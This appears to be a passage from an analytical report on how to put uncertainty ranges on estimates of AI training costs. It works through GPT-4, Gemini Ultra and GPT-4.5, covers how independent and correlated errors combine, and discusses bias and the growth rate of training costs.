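GPT-4's interval of $12 million to $160 million contains the other two estimates for the final run, $63 million and $78 million, but that doesn't show that the estimates agree. Gemini Ultra's interval of $6 million to $150 million excludes the rental estimate of $191 million, though both estimates could still be right.

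The interval allows for errors in chip-hours, hardware prices and the other inputs to the run's ownership cost. Rental cost is a different quantity, so the two costs for Gemini Ultra would differ even if every input were known exactly, and both could be right.

Yafah Edelman's rough estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $500 million also refers to the price of buying the cluster, so it can be compared with the purchase price range of $400 million to $1.6 billion. It falls inside that range, so the gap between $500 million and $800 million is within the uncertainty in hardware prices.

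Sam Altman's minimum of $100 million is also inside the interval for GPT-4's ownership cost. If the errors are lognormal, there is about a one in eight chance that the true cost was above $100 million. So even on the narrowest reading of Altman's remark, it would not be very surprising if he and the estimators were both right.

Epoch AI's database is much less confident about GPT-4. As Epoch AI explains in its documentation, each entry has one of three labels, which correspond to 90% intervals for the most uncertain of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size:

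- "Confident" means within a factor of 3.
- "Likely" means within a factor of 10.
- "Speculative" means within a factor of 31.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry because the model's compute estimate is based on secondhand reporting. Charts mark such entries with a small question mark.

A factor of 31 is too wide for GPT-4's cost. It would put the training compute anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end is close to Epoch AI's figure for Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, and the high end is above Epoch's figure for Grok 4, which xAI released more than two years after GPT-4. The labels are broad categories, so any estimate too uncertain for "likely" gets the full factor of 31.

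Cottier and colleagues' factor-of-three range for chip-hours is reasonable if the leaked description of the cluster is roughly right. But it makes little allowance for the description being badly wrong, in which case the error could be much larger than a factor of three.

### How errors in several inputs combine

If chip-hours could be wrong by a factor of three and the price of a chip by a factor of two, the uncertainty range for the cost should be narrower than a factor of six, the product of the two. The cost would be wrong by a factor of six only if both inputs were wrong by the full amount in the same direction. If the errors are independent, one will often offset part of the other.

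For lognormal errors there is a simple rule. Write each input's range as a factor *f*, so that the range runs from the estimate divided by *f* to the estimate multiplied by *f*. Then take the natural logarithm of each factor, square the logarithms, add the squares and take the square root:

**ln(combined factor) = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …]**

For factors of three and two, the combined factor is 3.7, and its reciprocal is 0.27. Rounded to one digit, these match the 4 and 0.3 that Cottier and colleagues published from their full simulation for GPUs.

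Because the rule squares the logarithms, the largest uncertainty has the most effect on the combined factor. Adding the server ratio, which ranges from 1.3 to 2.1, raises that factor only from 3.67 to 3.75. Knowing the exact price of the chips would reduce the 3.67 to 3, and knowing the exact chip-hours would reduce it to 2.

Sensitivity tests in the same paper also suggest that many of the assumptions matter little. Cottier and colleagues varied when a developer received its chips and when it started training, which changed their estimates by −4% to +10% on average. More than doubling the depreciation rate, to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, raised the estimates by 30%. These changes are small compared with a factor of three in chip-hours.

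### GPT-4.5 as a worked example

Epoch AI published ranges for the inputs to its GPT-4.5 estimate. It started from the number of chips because it had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the training compute. The evidence included satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and another organisation's estimate of the cluster's size. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so Epoch AI sees a 10% chance that the true value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above. The middle values in the table are geometric means.

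| Input | 10th percentile | Middle | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Rental price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| **Cost if every input has this value** | **$130 million** | **$390 million** | **$1.2 billion** |

An uncertainty range of $130 million to $1.2 billion is wider than the inputs justify. If the three inputs are independent, the chance that all of them are at or below their 10th percentiles is one in a thousand.

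The number of chips could be off by a factor of 1.58 in either direction, the duration by 1.35 and the price by 1.41. Treated as independent errors, these combine to a factor of 1.9, so there is an 80% chance that the true cost is between about $200 million (the 10th percentile) and $750 million (the 90th). A 90% interval, like the one Cottier and colleagues use, would be $170 million to $900 million.

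About half of the uncertainty, measured by the squared logarithms, comes from the size of the cluster. If OpenAI disclosed only the number of chips, the 80% range would shrink to a factor of 1.6 in either direction, and its middle would also move, perhaps by a lot.

The range also depends on Epoch AI having found the right site. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 somewhere else, or at several sites at once, satellite images of Goodyear would reveal little about the number of chips used for training.

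Epoch AI's ranges are much wider when it has no evidence about a cluster. For Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video model, Epoch's 10th and 90th percentiles for training compute are 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilization on H100s and $2 per chip-hour, that compute would cost $1.4 million to $140 million. The range for GPT-4o is 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $14 million to $70 million on the same assumptions.

### Other figures for the same model

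Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run cost about $400 million, almost the same as the $390 million obtained from the middle values. A footnote in its later article, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), puts the cost slightly below Grok 4's, which it gives as around $500 million. The main text uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining as an illustrative figure. Both numbers are close to or within the 80% range.

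However, the comparison with Grok 4 may mix ownership and rental costs. Epoch AI's cost table, which uses the ownership method, also lists Grok 4 at $500 million, while the $390 million for GPT-4.5 is a rental cost. GPT-4.5's middle value of 185 million chip-hours would cost about $150 million to $220 million at the ownership costs per H100-hour calculated for Llama 3.1-405B.

The Wall Street Journal published a training cost figure before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Seetharaman (2024), in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, called the project by its internal name, Orion, and Fortune (2025) later confirmed that this was GPT-4.5. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, the Journal wrote that a six-month training run can cost roughly half a billion dollars, based on public and private estimates of various aspects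 of the training.

The Journal's figure of half a billion dollars over six months is about $2.7 million a day, compared with $3.2 million a day for Epoch AI's middle values. At the Journal's rate, a 122-day run would cost about $330 million, so the two estimates agree well for runs of the same length. But the Journal did not identify its public and private estimates in that passage, so the agreement may be partly due to shared evidence.

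The Journal's figure is what such a run can cost, but an AI-generated abstract of Seetharaman's article states that OpenAI conducted several runs "each costing approximately half a billion dollars".

Fortune (2025), citing the Journal, reported that OpenAI conducted at least two large runs for Orion, each lasting several months. Two runs at $390 million each would cost $780 million, just above the 80% range for GPT-4.5. That total would not contradict the range, because Epoch AI counted only the run that produced the released model.

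### Ranges for rental estimates

Cottier and colleagues gave no intervals for individual rental estimates. The ranges in this section are new calculations that use the rule for combining independent errors, and no publisher has endorsed them.

When a model's chip-hours are inferred, they carry the same factor of three uncertainty. The uncertainty in the hourly price depends on the chip. For A100s, estimates and reports of what large customers paid range from about $1.00 to $1.50, within a factor of 1.4 of the $1.37 used for Stanford HAI's GPT-4 figure. H100 prices vary more. The $2.00 to $7.20 range used for Llama 3.1-405B extends a factor of 1.9 either way from its geometric mean. Combining a factor of 3 for chip-hours with a factor of 1.5 to 2 for price gives 3.2 to 3.7, so a rental estimate of this kind should carry an uncertainty range of about a factor of 3 to 4.

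If the developer disclosed its chip-hours, the main uncertainty is the price. The hours can still be wrong because of stoppages or unclear scope, and combining a 20% allowance for that with the price uncertainty gives a factor of between 1.6 and 2. A factor of 2 is safer because the rental estimates missed the disclosed costs by a factor of 1.3 for OPT-175B and 1.7 for BLOOM. The OPT-175B error would exceed a factor of 2 if Meta paid for the hours when the run had stopped.

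| Kind of figure | Suggested factor either way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rental, chip-hours inferred | 3 to 4 | GPT-4, $78 million: $22–270 million |
| Rental, chip-hours inferred | 3 to 4 | Gemini Ultra, $191 million: $55–670 million |
| Rental, chip-hours disclosed | 2 | DeepSeek-V3, $5.6 million: $2.8–11 million |
| Development computing, ownership prices | 4 | GPT-4, $88 million: $21–370 million |

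The examples with inferred chip-hours use a factor of 3.5. The last row adds the uncertainty in the development multiplier, which ranges from 1.2 to 4, a factor of 1.8 either way. This raises the combined factor only from 3.7 to 4.2. Staff costs would need their own range because they don't depend on chip prices.

For Gemini Ultra, even a factor of 4 may be too small, because no leak describes the cluster. Allowing a factor of 5 for chip-hours and 2 for the price gives a combined factor of 5.8 and a range of $33 million to $1.1 billion.

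Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides one check on estimates inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI used this method to estimate the model's training compute at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $50 million at 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour. Dario Amodei said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so the estimate is at worst too high by a factor of two or three. Epoch AI lists Amodei's remark in the same entry, so this isn't a blind test.

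A range is useful only if its centre is sensible. Stanford HAI's estimate of $170 million for Llama 3.1-405B already uses a high price, and applying a factor of 2 to it gives $85 million to $340 million. The upper end would require about $11 per H100-hour, well above any price considered for Llama, while the lower end excludes the $62 million cost at $2 an hour. Starting from the geometric mean of $2.00 and $7.20 an hour instead gives $117 million, with a range of $58 million to $234 million that covers the cost at every rental price considered for the model.

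Ownership estimates vary by a similar amount even when the chip-hours are known. Epoch AI's cost table gives $50 million for Llama 3.1-405B, whose chip-hours are published. The two hardware prices tried earlier gave $26 million and $36 million, so the highest estimate is nearly double the lowest.

Estimates of carbon emissions raise the same problem. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, sets its error ranges by how much a developer has disclosed:

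- ±5–15% when the energy or compute data are good.
- ±40–70% when the compute is known but the hardware and its efficiency are not.
- ±90–150% when the compute is also a guess.

Emissions estimates, like cost estimates, come from multiplying uncertain inputs. Percentages work badly for the widest range, because subtracting 150% from an estimate gives negative emissions. A factor avoids this, because dividing a positive estimate by a factor always gives a positive result.

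### Errors that move together

The rule for combining errors assumes that they are independent, which is often wrong. The number of chips and the length of a run tend to move in opposite directions, because a developer with more chips can finish the same training sooner. A correlation of −0.5 between the errors in GPT-4.5's cluster size and duration would narrow the 80% range to about $230–670 million, while a correlation of +0.5 would widen it to about $190–830 million. The errors could be positively correlated if an estimator overestimated OpenAI's ambitions and so guessed both too many chips and too long a run.

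If all three inputs moved together perfectly, the 80% range would be the full $130 million to $1.2 billion. Combining all the low values to get the bottom of the range, and all the high values to get the top, is therefore correct in the extreme case where all the errors have a common cause.

The same error can also affect many models at once. Cottier and colleagues valued every generation of Google's chip by the same method, so if that method sets the cost too high, it does so for all 19 TPU models in their sample, and adding up or averaging those models would not cancel the error. *Hugging Carbon* gives a total of about 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 5,227 models, ±40%. The ±40% is an average of the typical uncertainty in each disclosure group, weighted by the group's share of emissions. That calculation is suited to errors that are all in the same direction. Independent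 errors would partly cancel across thousands of models, unless a few large models accounted for most of the total.

Shared errors matter less when comparing two models, because they partly cancel in the ratio of the two estimates. The rental intervals for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra overlap heavily, but with independent errors of a factor of three in each model's chip-hours and 1.5 in each price, there is about an 80% chance that Gemini Ultra would have cost more to rent. Under the ownership method, the published intervals imply only about a 60% chance that GPT-4 cost more, before accounting for doubts about what Google paid for its chips.

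### Bias

The published intervals can't show whether the estimates are biased, that is, consistently too high or too low. This is because Cottier and colleagues divided the simulated costs by their median, which automatically put their own estimate in the middle.

Public rental prices and Nvidia's list prices tend to make cost estimates too high. An overestimate of training compute, like the one Anthropic disclosed for its Claude models, can also make them too high.

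Other biases make estimates too low, such as leaving buildings and interest out of the ownership method or ignoring stoppages. Cottier and colleagues also left out the cost of acquiring training data, and warned that if the level of their estimates was biased, the first billion-dollar run could come sooner than they projected.

Using public prices makes rental estimates too high, while leaving out building and interest costs makes ownership estimates too low. These biases don't cancel because they apply to different figures. An estimator who knows the direction and rough size of a bias should correct for it before adding a range. For instance, someone who expects a 30% discount should lower the price by 30% and then allow for uncertainty about the discount. Widening the range in both directions instead would include a surcharge that nobody expects.

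### Growth rates are firmer than levels

Cottier and colleagues' ownership, rental and purchase-price estimates are at very different levels but grow at nearly the same rate.

| Basis | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 2.4 times | 2.0–2.9 | 41 |
| Rental | 2.5 times | 2.1–3.1 | 36 |
| Purchase price of the cluster | 2.5 times | 2.1–3.0 | 40 |
| Ownership, without TPU models | 3.0 times | 2.4–3.7 | 22 |

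If every cost estimate in a series is double the true value, the growth rate and the ratio between any two costs are still correct. Random errors also affect a trend less than they affect the estimate for a single model. If the estimates for 41 models spread evenly over eight years had independent errors of a factor of three, the growth rate would be uncertain by only about 8% either way.

Errors that change over time affect the estimated growth rate. If the oldest estimate in an eight-year series were correct and the newest twice too high, true growth of 2.2 times a year would appear as 2.4. The choice of models also affects the rate. Cottier and colleagues found that excluding the TPU models changed it by a statistically significant amount, while the difference between the growth rates for ownership and rental costs was not significant.

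Epoch AI's publications now give two growth rates for training costs. Its data pages still give 2.4 times a year, from research by Cottier and colleagues, but its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives 3.5 times a year. The main difference is the starting date. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites Epoch AI for growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020.

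The higher rate is consistent with the rest of the dashboard, which shows that compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, and dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year.

The growth rate calculated from the table of ownership costs on Epoch AI's website depends heavily on the starting date. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of all 59 costs, which begin in September 2016, gives growth of about 2.7 times a year. Using only the 38 models from 2020 onwards gives about 4.6, or about 4.0 without two models that have suspiciously low costs of $4,000 each. Neither fit exactly reproduces a published rate, and the selection of models may differ, but the later start makes growth look faster. Expensive early game-playing systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero at $600,000 in 2017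 and OpenAI Five at $4 million in 2019, flatten the longer trend by raising its beginning.

An older estimate falls between the two published rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covered 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and found that training costs grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. According to the paper, the true costs could be several times larger or smaller than its estimates.

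The difference between annual cost growth of 2.4 times and 3.5 times is small over one year but compounds in long projections. After five years, costs would be about 80 times as high at the lower rate and 525 times as high at the higher one.

Uncertainty about the starting cost affects such projections less. Cottier and colleagues started from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and projected that the most expensive announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. With the same growth rate of 2.4 times per year, starting from $160 million, the top of GPT-4's interval, brings that date forward to spring 2025. Starting from $12 million, the bottom of the interval, delays it to spring 2028, so a thirteenfold range in GPT-4's cost shifts the projected date by three years.
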